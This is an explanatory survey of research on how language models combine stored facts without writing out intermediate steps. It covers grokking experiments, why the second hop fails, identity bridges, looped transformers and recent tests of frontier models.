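The calculation in the table with Alice and Raul is the same whether or not living in Paris has anything to do with speaking French. If "French" were replaced with "Java", the programming language, the network would predict that Raul writes Java because Alice does.

Huang and colleagues tested this in five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one on five pairs of facts and implications at a time, giving the implication for only 20% of the invented people. One set paired cities with their real languages, and the others used false or arbitrary pairings. The table shows the average rank of the expected answer for the remaining people, where 0 is best.

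| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

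A model that guessed at random among the five languages would average 2. The models did better than that in 17 of the 20 results for false or arbitrary pairs. They had extended an accidental association to people it was never stated for, sometimes after only four complete examples of each pair.

But accidental associations didn't spread as readily as true ones. Every model did best on the correct languages, and Qwen apparently failed to learn the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues think true associations are easier because they agree with what the models learned in pretraining. Another possible explanation is that the models can retrieve a true pairing, such as Paris and French, from pretraining, as OLMo did for Tokyo, but can get an invented one only from the fine-tuning examples. The results show that the process in the theory can produce false conclusions, but they don't show that it produces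 all the true ones.

### Which known facts support new ones

A model that learns a new fact doesn't always extend it to related cases, even when the facts connecting them are true and the model can recall them. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They told a model that in a certain novel the emblem of Paris shows a crab, along with similar facts about other places, but never mentioned continents. They then asked for the emblem of a place they had left out, such as Munich. The model can do better than guessing only by using its existing knowledge of which places belong together.

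They repeated this with 70 relations in eleven models of 2 to 27 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe, a simple classifier, could read the original answer from the model's hidden state at the place's name. The better the probe did on a relation, the more the new fact spread, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the relation, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples.

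The probe also helped to predict mistakes. If a model gives Munich a zebra as its emblem, it has treated Munich as though it were in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated wrong emblems back into the locations they implied. These locations matched the probe's leading guesses more often than they matched the answers the original model favoured when prompted directly. A model may therefore answer that Munich is in Europe and still extend a new fact to it as if it were somewhere else. True and false conclusions can both come from a model extending a new fact to whatever its internal representations group together.

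## When training teaches a network to combine facts

To find out what kind of training lets a model combine facts, researchers train small networks from scratch on invented facts, so they know every fact that appears in the training data, how often and in what form. The drawback is that the facts are few and the text describing them is far more uniform than ordinary writing.

### A world of random facts

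Many of these studies follow a design from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). Wang, Yue and colleagues created 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They gave each entity 20 of the relations and linked each of those to another entity picked at random, which made 40,000 single facts. Each entity and relation was one token with no meaning outside the experiment. The network was a small 8-layer transformer built like GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

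The training data contained all 40,000 single facts, along with combined examples. Each combined example gives a starting entity and two relations, (e1, r1, r2), and has e3 as the answer, but omits the bridge entity. The researchers built these examples from only 95% of the single facts, the in-distribution facts. The other 2,000, the out-of-distribution facts, appeared in training only as single facts.

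An in-distribution fact leads to a bridge entity that has, on average, 19 in-distribution facts of its own, so there are about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 possible chains. In one experiment the network saw 7.2 combined examples for every in-distribution fact. That is 273,600 examples, or 38% of the possible chains. The researchers could then run two tests:

- Withheld chains of in-distribution facts show whether the network can join familiar facts in new pairs.
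- Chains of two out-of-distribution facts show whether it can join facts it has only met alone. Models failed a test of this kind with Russ and Hay.

In this design the two kinds of fact share the same entities. *DiscoLoop* (2026) uses a stricter version with two separate sets of entities, so no entity in the second set appears in a combined example.

### Generalization long after memorization

After about 14,000 training steps, Wang and colleagues' network got more than 99% of its training examples right. Its accuracy on withheld in-distribution chains had never passed 9.2% by then, so it had mostly memorized the examples. The researchers kept training for around 50 times as many steps, and accuracy on the withheld chains climbed to nearly 100%, a kind of late generalization called grokking. On chains of out-of-distribution facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

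It is strange that a network should change its method after it already fits the training data. Wang and colleagues explain it by storage. Their training included weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions that need less of them. Let φ be the number of combined examples per in-distribution fact. A network that memorizes everything stores

40,000 + 38,000φ

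facts, which is 313,600 at φ = 7.2. A network that combines facts stores at most

40,000 + 38,000 = 78,000

whatever φ is. (It needs a second copy of many facts because its lower layers find the bridge entity and its upper layers look up what follows from it.) The saving is slight when combined examples are few and grows with every example added.

Several results fit this account. A higher φ made the network generalize sooner, and so did stronger weight decay. Adding more entities at a fixed φ did not change how many passes through the data the network needed to generalize. With the logit lens, the researchers could read the bridge entity in a middle layer from the start of grokking, but it had little influence on the answer at first and much more later. The network had apparently learned the first hop before the second.

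With 18 examples per fact (φ = 18), the network reached 96.7% accuracy on withheld chains before it finished fitting the training data, so there was no real delay. But those examples cover about 95% of all the chains that exist in this world, so there was very little left to infer.

These ratios are probably the least realistic part of the design. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) defend them in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* by arguing that ordinary text probably contains more chains of facts than isolated facts. That may be true, but a document that connects Stevie Wonder's song to his mother will normally name Stevie Wonder, while the combined examples in these experiments never name the bridge.

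Wang and colleagues also trained their network to predict only the last item of each example, whereas real language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this matters, using networks they had designed to succeed on out-of-distribution facts. Two designs scored almost 100% when trained on answers alone. When trained on every token, one never passed 1%, while the other's accuracy peaked at 78% on average and usually declined afterwards. Results from answer-only training may therefore not apply to real language models.

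### Comparing and chaining

Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the network had to compare two facts. They gave each of 1,000 entities a value from 1 to 20 for each of 20 attributes, such as age. They trained the network on these single facts and on comparisons between entities ("younger", "older" or "the same"), but left 10% of the facts out of the training comparisons.

Again the network generalized only after long training, but this time it also succeeded on the out-of-distribution facts. The results differ because of when the network can look up the two facts each task needs. To compare Ann's age with Bob's, it can retrieve both ages at once, because the question names both people. The lower layers retrieved each age at that person's token, and the upper layers compared them. The network needs only one stored copy of each age, and an age that has never appeared in a comparison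 is stored in the same place as one that has.

To chain two facts, the network must find the bridge entity before it can look up the second fact, and by then the signal has moved to higher layers. If a fact has never served as a second step in training, nothing has pushed the network to store a copy of it in those layers.

The success at comparison seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models performed close to chance when comparing university majors. Wang and colleagues used 20 possible values, while Allen-Zhu and Li used 100. They also mixed comparisons with single facts from the start and trained far beyond the point of memorization. Any of these might explain the difference.

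In a harder version, the researchers removed some people's ages from the training data and gave only comparisons between those people and others. Suppose the network learns that Ann is younger than Carl, Carl is 30, Dora is 40, and Dora is younger than Bob. It follows that Ann is younger than Bob, although no example compares them or gives either one's age. The network answered 99.3% of such questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It could also state most of the missing ages without being trained to do so.

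GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the relevant facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3% on the same questions. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores don't indicate how current models would do. The comparison also favored the small network, which had trained at length on 563,000 facts and comparisons from this one world.

### Three stages of learning

Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution test used chains in which both facts were out-of-distribution. Ye and colleagues built a world of the same size and tested the mixed chains too. The network first memorized its training data. The table shows what happened after that:

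| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | Succeeds in a second stage |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Succeeds in a third stage, after much more training |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Fails throughout |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Fails throughout |

So the network could use a fact it had seen only in isolation, if that fact was the first step in the chain. To check that position was the cause, the researchers removed every training example that used certain in-distribution facts as the second step, but still allowed those facts as the first. The network then failed on new chains that needed those facts second, while its other answers were no worse. The network also learned to use facts as a second step sooner when they appeared there more often in training.

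The third stage is fragile. The network reached it when 80% of the single facts were in-distribution, but not when 50% or 30% were. The training data also had to include the in-distribution facts on their own. Ye and colleagues trained a larger network, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, on the same data. It went through all three stages, but its accuracy in the third fluctuated. In chains of three facts, only the first could be out-of-distribution.

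Llama's earlier results fit this pattern. The model sometimes succeeded when only the first fact was new, as with Nadia and Scala, and failed when both facts were new, as with Russ and Hay. But pretrained models don't always follow the pattern, since OLMo could sometimes use a newly learned fact as the second step.

Ye and colleagues also trained a network on combined examples without including any single facts. It still learned to answer new in-distribution chains, but more slowly. In another run, they left out some single facts but kept the chains that depended on them, and the network could later state the missing facts. When they left out all the in-distribution single facts, the network could state some of them early in training but later lost that ability, while its two-hop answers kept improving. A network can evidently use a fact inside a chain without being able to state it, which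 is the reverse of the usual compositionality gap.

### What each extra hop costs

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training a network needs to combine longer chains of facts. They invented 500 people, divided them into five tiers of 100, and connected each person to people in the next tier through 20 relations, such as "instructor". Every question starts from someone in the bottom tier. A typical two-hop question is "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?"

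The network was a 12-layer GPT-2 that saw every single fact, plus a sample of the questions with their answers. The researchers tried training sets of increasing size until accuracy on new questions passed 80%:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20² × 100 = 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20³ × 100 = 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
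| 4 | 20⁴ × 100 = 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The number of training questions needed grows tenfold with each added hop. If that continued, five hops would take about 20 million questions. The share of possible questions needed for training halves with each hop, so the network infers more from each example as chains get longer, but not nearly enough to offset the growth in the number of chains.

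These figures are coarse because the researchers did not try fewer than 20,000 questions for two hops, and the next smaller set they tried for three and four hops was half the size. Still, accuracy changed abruptly between sizes, rising from 6.3% with 1 million four-hop questions to 100% with 2 million. In a smaller world with 10 relations, the number of questions needed grew from 4,000 for two hops to 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four, or four to five times per hop. In both worlds, each added hop multiplied the data needed by roughly half the number of relations.

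Longer chains involve more lookups and more combinations of relations. To separate the two, Yao and colleagues fixed the relations used in the first two hops of every four-hop question, which left 1 × 1 × 20 × 20 = 400 combinations, the same number as in the two-hop task. The network still had to go through four steps, but 20,000 questions were now enough. The number of questions needed therefore seems to depend much more on the variety of chains than on their length.

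The order of training also matters a lot. When the network learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, plus 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop ones. Mixing the same kinds of question from the start helped little. Pretrained GPT-2 and larger versions of GPT-2, with up to about 770 million weights, showed the same growth when trained without this ordering.

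Longer chains need more layers too. In the smaller world, a network with two layers reached only 31% on two-hop questions, and it took four layers to pass 80% on four-hop ones. Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d is the length of the list of numbers for each token, and H is the number of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The proof covers the hardest sets of relations and assumes that the starting entity doesn't affect where the network attends. For a network like theirs (d = 768, H = 12) at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would permit a chain of a million hops in a single layer. The proof shows that the required depth eventually grows in proportion to k, but it can't explain why four hops need more layers than two.

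All these questions recombine facts that the network had practised combining. They correspond to the easier of Wang and colleagues' two tests.

### Friends and enemies

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* applies the strict version of the design to English sentences. Each of its 100,000 invented people has a friend, an enemy, and ordinary attributes such as a birthday and an employer. The researchers split the people into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friend and enemy came from the same group. Biographies stated the individual facts about everyone. Only the first group, the exposed people, also appeared in text that combined two facts.

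The researchers tried nine formats for the extra text about the exposed people. Some used sentences, and others used bare triples like those in databases. Some left out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"), and others named it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the network on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group. The table shows seven of the nine formats.

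| Extra text about exposed people | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, held-out | Single facts, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences without the bridge | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences naming the bridge | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Both kinds of sentence | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Triples without the bridge | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Triples naming the bridge | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Both kinds of sentence and both kinds of triple | 76% | 1% | 82% |

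The result hardly varies for held-out people. Even when the network answered both single-fact questions about them correctly, its success rate on the matching two-hop question rounded to zero. So although some of the extra text crowded out the biographies and made the network worse at single facts, that doesn't explain the failure. A Llama-style network of the same size gave similar results, with two-hop accuracy of at most 78% for exposed people and at most 2% for held-out people.

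Text that names the bridge did not help on its own, perhaps because it makes the task too easy. Once "Delia Crane" appears, the network can predict "Ashford" from Delia's own biography, so it isn't trained to find her birthplace when her name is missing. Text that names the bridge did raise accuracy in some formats when combined with text that omits it.

The 76% for exposed people is less impressive than it looks. "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" is a two-hop conclusion stated outright. The fine-tuning questions left out a quarter of the exposed people, but the pretraining text covered them, so a network could answer many test questions by recalling a stated fact. One of the study's own figures suggests that this happened. With the format that reached 76%, the network named a person's friend or enemy correctly only 60% of the time. If it had to identify the friend before finding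 the friend's birthday, it should not have done better on the birthday. (The figures come from separate analyses that don't agree perfectly, so this is a hint and not a proof.)

Three-hop accuracy also stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone, including exposed people. A network that had learned a general method for following one fact to the next might have answered at least some three-hop questions. The researchers suspect that the extra text taught associations about particular people instead of a reusable method.

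### Whether exposure is necessary

The researchers conclude that a model can combine facts about someone only if that person appeared in combined text during pretraining. But their networks were very small, and they tried all nine formats only on networks with about 124 million weights. They trained networks of 354 million and 774 million weights without the combined text, so those runs did not test whether a larger network that saw combined text about some people could then combine facts about the others.

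They give two reasons for thinking that size doesn't matter. The first is that the compositionality gap persisted in GPT-3 up to 175 billion weights. But models with this gap still combined some facts correctly, and in the Llama 3 family the gap mostly shrank as models grew. Those tests also used real facts, which nobody had sorted into exposed and unexposed.

An ability missing at 774 million weights can still appear in larger networks. *Physics of Language Models* found that transformers with fewer than 8 billion weights stayed near random guessing on a simple two-hop task, while those with 8 billion reached about 50%. That experiment put the facts in the prompt, which makes the task different and probably easier. However, Wang and colleagues found that larger networks learned faster but still failed on the same chains, and Ye and colleagues' network with 1.5 billion weights followed the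 same stages as their small one. The evidence that size alone won't help is fairly good up to 1.5 billion weights but thin beyond that.

Their second reason is that adding weights cannot make up for a missing training signal. This argument is better, but it assumes that the signal has to be combined text about the same people. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) tested a closely related assumption with an ordinary 8-layer network and a small version of Wang and colleagues' world that had 200 entities and 20 relations.

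In a two-hop example (e1, r1, r2), the network holds the bridge entity at the position of r1. Venuto and Venuto therefore taught every single fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front:

(placeholder, e2, r2) → e3

This change puts e2 where the network would hold the bridge entity in a two-hop question, though the example still contains only one fact. The network had answered almost none of the questions that chained out-of-distribution facts correctly, and after the change it answered all of them correctly. None of those facts had appeared in a combined example.

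The researchers then removed parts of the method. When only the out-of-distribution facts had the placeholder version, the network failed on them. When only some of them had it, the network partly succeeded. Without any combined examples, it failed on all chains, including the in-distribution ones. Training therefore has to include combined examples for some facts, though not all, and present the other facts in a form that links them to those examples.

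*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a different necessary condition. In its simplified setting, a network can join two facts only if it also trains on examples that map the bridge entity to itself. Venuto and Venuto trained with such examples but without any that combined facts, and accuracy stayed at zero. The necessary conditions evidently depend on the set-up, and the claim about the invented biographies probably needs the same qualification.

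In the placeholder experiment, the network succeeded only partly by the end of training when the world had 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The two kinds of fact also involved the same entities, so a bridge entity in the test had usually appeared in combined examples through its other facts. The held-out friends and enemies had no such connection, which makes their case harder. But Zhang and Chen kept their two sets of entities completely separate, and some of their networks, which run the same layers twice, still combined facts about entities that had never appeared in a combined example.

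## Why the second step fails, and what reusing layers changes

A small network can know a fact perfectly and still be unable to use it as the second step of a chain. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traces this failure to particular layers. Its researchers trained an 8-layer network in an invented world of the same size as Wang and colleagues', then tested it on four kinds of new two-hop question:

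| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | Nearly 100% |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Over 80% |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Near 0% |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Near 0% |

As in Ye and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the second fact.

### What the upper layers learn

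The network reads each question as a starting entity followed by two relations. The tokens are meaningless, but with real names a question might be "Imagine", "performer", "spouse". Using the logit lens, the researchers could read the bridge entity, here John Lennon, at the "performer" token by layer 5. In later layers, the answer became more probable at the "spouse" token. Apparently the lower layers did the first lookup and layers 6 to 8 did the second.

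The researchers then tested whether the network represented Lennon the same way regardless of which fact led to him. "Imagine" and "performer" lead to Lennon, as do "Yoko Ono" and "spouse". They took the layer-5 state from one such fact and inserted it into a two-hop question that reached the same entity through another fact. Early in training, the network rarely answered correctly after the swap. It began to answer correctly with states from in-distribution facts at about the time it began to solve new in-distribution chains. It did so with states from out-of-distribution facts later, as it began to solve chains that start with such a fact. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network's answers depended on what the state contained.

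This explains the second row of the table. Once the model's internal state for Lennon is much the same regardless of which fact led to him, the upper layers can carry out the second step from that state, even if that fact has never appeared in a combined example.

The second step fails because learning a single fact doesn't train layers 6 to 8 to look it up. When the network learns that Lennon's spouse is Ono, it reads "Lennon" and "spouse", and the lower layers can find Ono by themselves. Layers 6 to 8 only have to turn the resulting state into the word "Ono". In a two-hop question, those layers receive Lennon and have to look up his spouse. Combined examples train them to do this, but only for in-distribution facts.

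To check this, the researchers tried to predict the network's final state from its layer-5 state with a linear map, which multiplies the state by one fixed table of numbers. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts but much worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers evidently did more than pass on an answer. The researchers also blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8 made little difference for single facts, but for two-hop questions, blocking it from "spouse" to "performer" in those layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

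### A bridge in the wrong form

Balesni and colleagues had suggested that a bridge learned as an output doesn't work as an input. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* reports a direct test of this on a GPT-2-style network. The researchers took the state the network formed after reading "Imagine" and "performer" and inserted it where the network would normally read "Lennon" before "spouse". When the network had never combined the facts involved, it completely failed to produce "Ono".

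The 8-layer network shows the same mismatch. Researchers compared its layer-5 state for a bridge entity with the layer-1 state it forms when it reads that entity's name. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.003, where 1 means the states point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

The upper layers can work despite a low score, because they have their own weights and can learn to use the bridge in any form, as they do for in-distribution facts. The second step fails because the upper layers, which receive Lennon in another form, don't store the fact about his spouse. The lower layers store it but have learned to use it only when his name is their input.

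### Training the upper layers directly

If this diagnosis is right, teaching the missing facts to the upper layers should be enough. The researchers collected the layer-5 states for entities and relations and paired them to match each out-of-distribution fact. They then fed the pairs into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answers. This added no combined examples, but accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question the network had failed. The extra training took 7,750 steps, after 3.5 million steps of ordinary training.

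That is good evidence for the diagnosis, but the method would be hard to use on a large language model because someone would have to know which layer holds the bridge. Biran and colleagues found that this varies between models and questions. With a cruder version, which fed the ordinary input representations of facts into layer 5, the network got almost every question right when only the second fact was out-of-distribution, but only about 4% when both were. Its accuracy when only the first fact was out-of-distribution fell from over 80% to about 6%.

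Venuto and Venuto avoided the failure by changing only the training data, teaching each individual fact a second time with a placeholder in front. It isn't obvious why this works, since the lower layers alone could still answer "placeholder, Lennon, spouse". Perhaps the upper layers already hold the in-distribution facts, so the network learns to use those layers for all placeholder examples, and the out-of-distribution facts then get stored there too. This would explain why the method failed when the in-distribution facts had no placeholder version. Venuto and Venuto similarly suggest that the shared format lets the network process both kinds of fact in the same way. In the full-size world, giving placeholders to only some of the out-of-distribution facts didn't help at all within the training they ran.

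### Teaching each entity to map to itself

The identity bridge is another change to the training data. For each bridge entity, it adds an example with that entity as both the input and the correct output. "Lennon" leads to "Lennon", which contains no information about the world. Ma and colleagues used similar statements to help models reverse facts, and the same calculation shows why they might help here. Each entry in this table is the strength with which a word pushes the network towards an answer:

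| | After reading "Imagine" | After reading "Lennon" |
|---|---|---|
| Produce "Lennon" | 1 | y |
| Produce "Ono" | x | 1 |

The two single facts set two entries to 1. As long as xy is no greater than 1,

(nuclear norm)² = 4 + (x − y)²

Training favours a small nuclear norm. Without the identity bridge, the minimum of 4 occurs whenever x and y are equal and lie between −1 and 1, so nothing favours connecting "Imagine" with Ono. The identity bridge sets y to 1, so the minimum occurs only at x = 1. The paper proves a fuller version for a one-layer network with fixed attention and one relation at each hop. *Feature Resemblance* describes a similar effect geometrically. In its simplified setting, identity examples make the representations of the starting entity and the bridge similar. Without those examples, the two representations stay almost at right angles.

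The network then has a direct link from "Imagine" to Ono and doesn't need to look up Lennon when it answers. This link is an unusual shortcut because the network built it during training from two separate facts.

A direct link works less well when a starting entity leads to several answers. The researchers raised the number of possible first relations from one to nine and kept a single second relation. In networks built like Llama, Qwen and Gemma, accuracy was nearly 100% with one first relation and fell steadily as they added more. Venuto and Venuto's failure with identity examples fits this trend, because their world had 20 relations that could occur at either hop. Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy in the GPT-2-style network. The state after "Imagine" and "performer" also moved closer to the state for "Lennon", so these settings may encourage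 a real two-step process.

The paper suggests that large language models acquire something like an identity bridge during pretraining, since they can repeat a word on request. This might help explain why Llama could sometimes use Scala as a bridge. But Llama can presumably repeat "Hay" just as easily, and it couldn't use Hay as a bridge, so being able to repeat a word isn't enough.

### Running the same layers twice

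Looped transformers deal with the missing second copy of a fact by using the same layers for both lookups. Each pass through the layers follows the rule

h(t+1) = F(h(t))

Here h(0) is the input representation of the question, F is the whole stack of layers, and h(t) is the state after t passes. F has the same weights every time. With two passes, the question about "Imagine" could go like this:

1. In the first pass, F looks up the performer of "Imagine", so h(1) contains Lennon at the token "performer".
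2. In the second pass, F starts from h(1). Attention brings Lennon to the token "spouse", F looks up his spouse, and h(2) contains Ono.

The second lookup uses the weights that already store who Lennon's spouse is as a standalone fact, so the network doesn't need a second copy of that fact. Running four layers twice takes about as much computation as running eight different layers once.

When the researchers behind the 8-layer network made its top four layers share weights with its bottom four, it began to answer the questions it had failed. They also tried a Llama-style network and real facts from Wikidata, written in ordinary language. The table shows the accuracy of the looped networks:

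| First fact | Second fact | GPT-2 style, invented facts | Llama style, invented facts | GPT-2 style, real facts | Llama style, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

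For the real facts, the researchers capped any one answer at 20% of the chains for each pair of relations, so guessing from the relations alone can't explain these scores. A smaller version with two distinct layers, each used twice, scored only about 10% when both facts were out-of-distribution. Networks that learn to write out the bridge do better, scoring nearly 100% on the same kind of question.

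The similarity between the two forms of the bridge entity rose from −0.003 to 0.81. When the same weights process both a name in the input and an entity the network has just looked up, training pushes the two towards a common form.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same benefit in a world of the same size. A four-layer network learned to combine two out-of-distribution facts when its layers ran twice, but never when they ran once. Running the layers four times reduced the training needed from 7,000 rounds of the data to about 2,000. An ordinary network with eight different layers, which does as much computation as two passes through the four, failed however long it trained.

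They explain the ordinary network's failure differently. For out-of-distribution facts, the bridge became readable only at layer 7 or later, which left too few layers for the second lookup. This may contribute to the failure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also failed when the first fact was in-distribution and the bridge was ready in time.

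### When the second pass can't use the bridge

Sharing weights makes the second fact available to the second pass, but F still has to recognize Lennon in the form the first pass produces. *DiscoLoop* isolates this problem by testing a looped network on a separate set of 500 entities that never appear in combined examples. The network answered 71.1% of new in-distribution questions but only 8.3% of out-of-distribution ones. In both cases, the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 after the first pass, but the state holding the bridge had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the input representation of the same entity.

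The researchers corrected the form of the bridge without any further training. Between the two passes, they replaced the state h at the first relation with

(1 − α)h + αe

where e is the input representation of whichever entity h predicted most strongly. With α = 0.1, out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, accuracy on both kinds of question approached 100%.

This result is the strongest evidence so far that a bridge can fail because of the form in which the network represents it. The intervention added neither a new fact nor the identity of the bridge, since e came from the network's own prediction. The result also fits Shi's finding that pretrained models did much better after being trained to represent a bridge as if they had just read its name.

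The plain looped network did much worse here than the looped networks in the previous table, probably because this test is harder. The two kinds of fact share no entities, and training included only two combined examples per in-distribution fact, compared with 7.2 in the other experiments.

The paper's design, also called DiscoLoop, builds the correction into the network. After each pass except the last, it adds a weighted average of the input representations of all possible tokens, with the most weight on the tokens the network predicts are most likely. This is a little like a chain of thought in which the network feeds a word back in without writing it down. DiscoLoop reached nearly 100% on both kinds of two-hop question. On three-hop questions about the separate entities, it reached about 65%, while the plain looped network stayed near zero. The benefit for ordinary language modelling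 was much smaller. In models with 440 million weights, the average score on seven standard tests rose from 49.3% to 50.5%.

### Longer chains

A looped network can run more passes after training than during it, so it might be able to follow longer chains than those it was trained on. Kohli and colleagues tested this with 200 entities and 10 relations. They trained networks on two-hop chains first and added longer ones whenever accuracy reached 95%. Every fact had appeared in training examples that combined facts, so only the length of the chain was new.

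A network trained on chains of up to 12 hops, with eight passes per question, could later answer chains of up to 19 hops if it ran more passes. One trained with six passes reached only 14. Without extra passes at test time, all the networks did poorly on chains longer than those in training. When each network trained on the longest chains it could learn, the eight-pass network learned 16 hops and later reached 24. Its 16 hops in training average two per pass, so a single pass can do more than one lookup.

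A network trained with a varying number of passes needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but very few additional steps to learn chains of up to 19. The hard part seems to be discovering the method, which the network can then quickly extend to longer chains.

As a network ran more passes, its preference for the right answer peaked and then declined, which researchers call overthinking. The decline was slower in networks trained with a varying number of passes. The results also depended on the starting weights. Kohli and colleagues normally set some of these to zero so that each layer initially left its input unchanged. With ordinary random starting weights, four of five runs of the same network could follow longer chains with extra passes, to varying degrees, and one could not.

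An earlier version of the experiment shows that such results can mislead. Networks trained on up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80. But when the researchers replaced internal states one at a time, the answers turned out to depend mainly on the last few relations. In that world, several entities could lead to the same one, so chains with different starting points could merge along the way, just as the literature laureate of a person's birth year is the same for everyone born in 1989. The researchers then redesigned the world so that no two entities led to the same one through the same relation. The results for 19 and 24 hops come from this redesigned version.

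### Storing facts and using them

Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied looping to ordinary text in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). Their Ouro models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion weights, were trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens and run their layers four times for each token.

To find out what looping improves, they trained much smaller networks on invented biographies and estimated how much information each one had memorized. Looping didn't increase storage, since the networks memorized about 2 bits per weight whether they ran their layers once or four times.

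Reusing layers did help networks use what they had stored. One task was to work out arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations without writing any steps. Three layers run four times scored 92.2%, compared with 11.0% for three layers run once and 34.8% for twelve different layers. On three-hop questions like those of Yao and colleagues, looped networks needed fewer examples than networks that ran the same layers once.

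These results are consistent with the idea that a looped network needs only one copy of each fact. Zhu and colleagues also prove that a simplified looped network can connect entities D steps apart in a number of passes that grows only with log₂ D. The network joins neighbouring steps in parallel, then joins the results into longer stretches. The proof doesn't cover Ouro's kind of attention, in which information moves only forwards through the text.

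Unlike some of Kohli and colleagues' networks, Ouro gained little from running more passes than it was trained with. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the smaller Ouro model scored 41.2% after one pass, 67.5% after four and 64.5% after eight.

In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) examined what the later passes do in Ouro. Their prompts stated who had which box and what colour each box contained, then asked questions such as what colour was in Bob's box, which takes two hops. After one pass, the two models answered at least 95% of the one-hop questions correctly, but only 58% and 65% of the two-hop ones. After three passes, they answered 94% and 99.5% of the two-hop questions correctly.

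The researchers took the last token's attention queries, the lists of numbers that help determine which other parts of the text it draws information from, and copied them from the third pass into the first. This corrected 90% and 97% of the questions that the models had got wrong after one pass and right after three. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, about the same as guessing among four colours.

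They also copied queries between two prompts in which Bob had different boxes. If the queries carried the finished answer, the model should have named the colour from the other prompt, but it did so only 13% and 8% of the time. In 45% and 48% of cases, it named the colour that its own prompt gave for the box Bob had in the other prompt. The queries often seem to carry an instruction to look in a particular box, which corresponds to the second lookup in the Lennon and Ono example. In the larger model, about a third of the answers instead followed the position of a line in the prompt.

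On more natural questions, the copied queries helped the larger model less and didn't help the smaller one. Mu and Wang also supplied all the facts in the prompt, so their experiment doesn't show whether Ouro's later passes retrieve a second fact from its weights.

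## How many steps current models take without writing them out

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out their steps. He turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a forecasting site. One was whether a model could, by 2026, give the sum of uranium's atomic number and Leonhard Euler's age at death. The harder one was whether it could name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

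Ryan Greenblatt tried both in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got the sum right in all 128 attempts. On the harder question, Gemini reached 80% accuracy with some help from the prompt, but Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's forecast was wrong.

A single question can be unusually easy, so he also wrote several hundred similar ones. At best, Opus 4.5 answered 86% of the sums correctly and Gemini 89%. When the models had to turn the sum into the name of an element, these figures fell to 7% and 36%.

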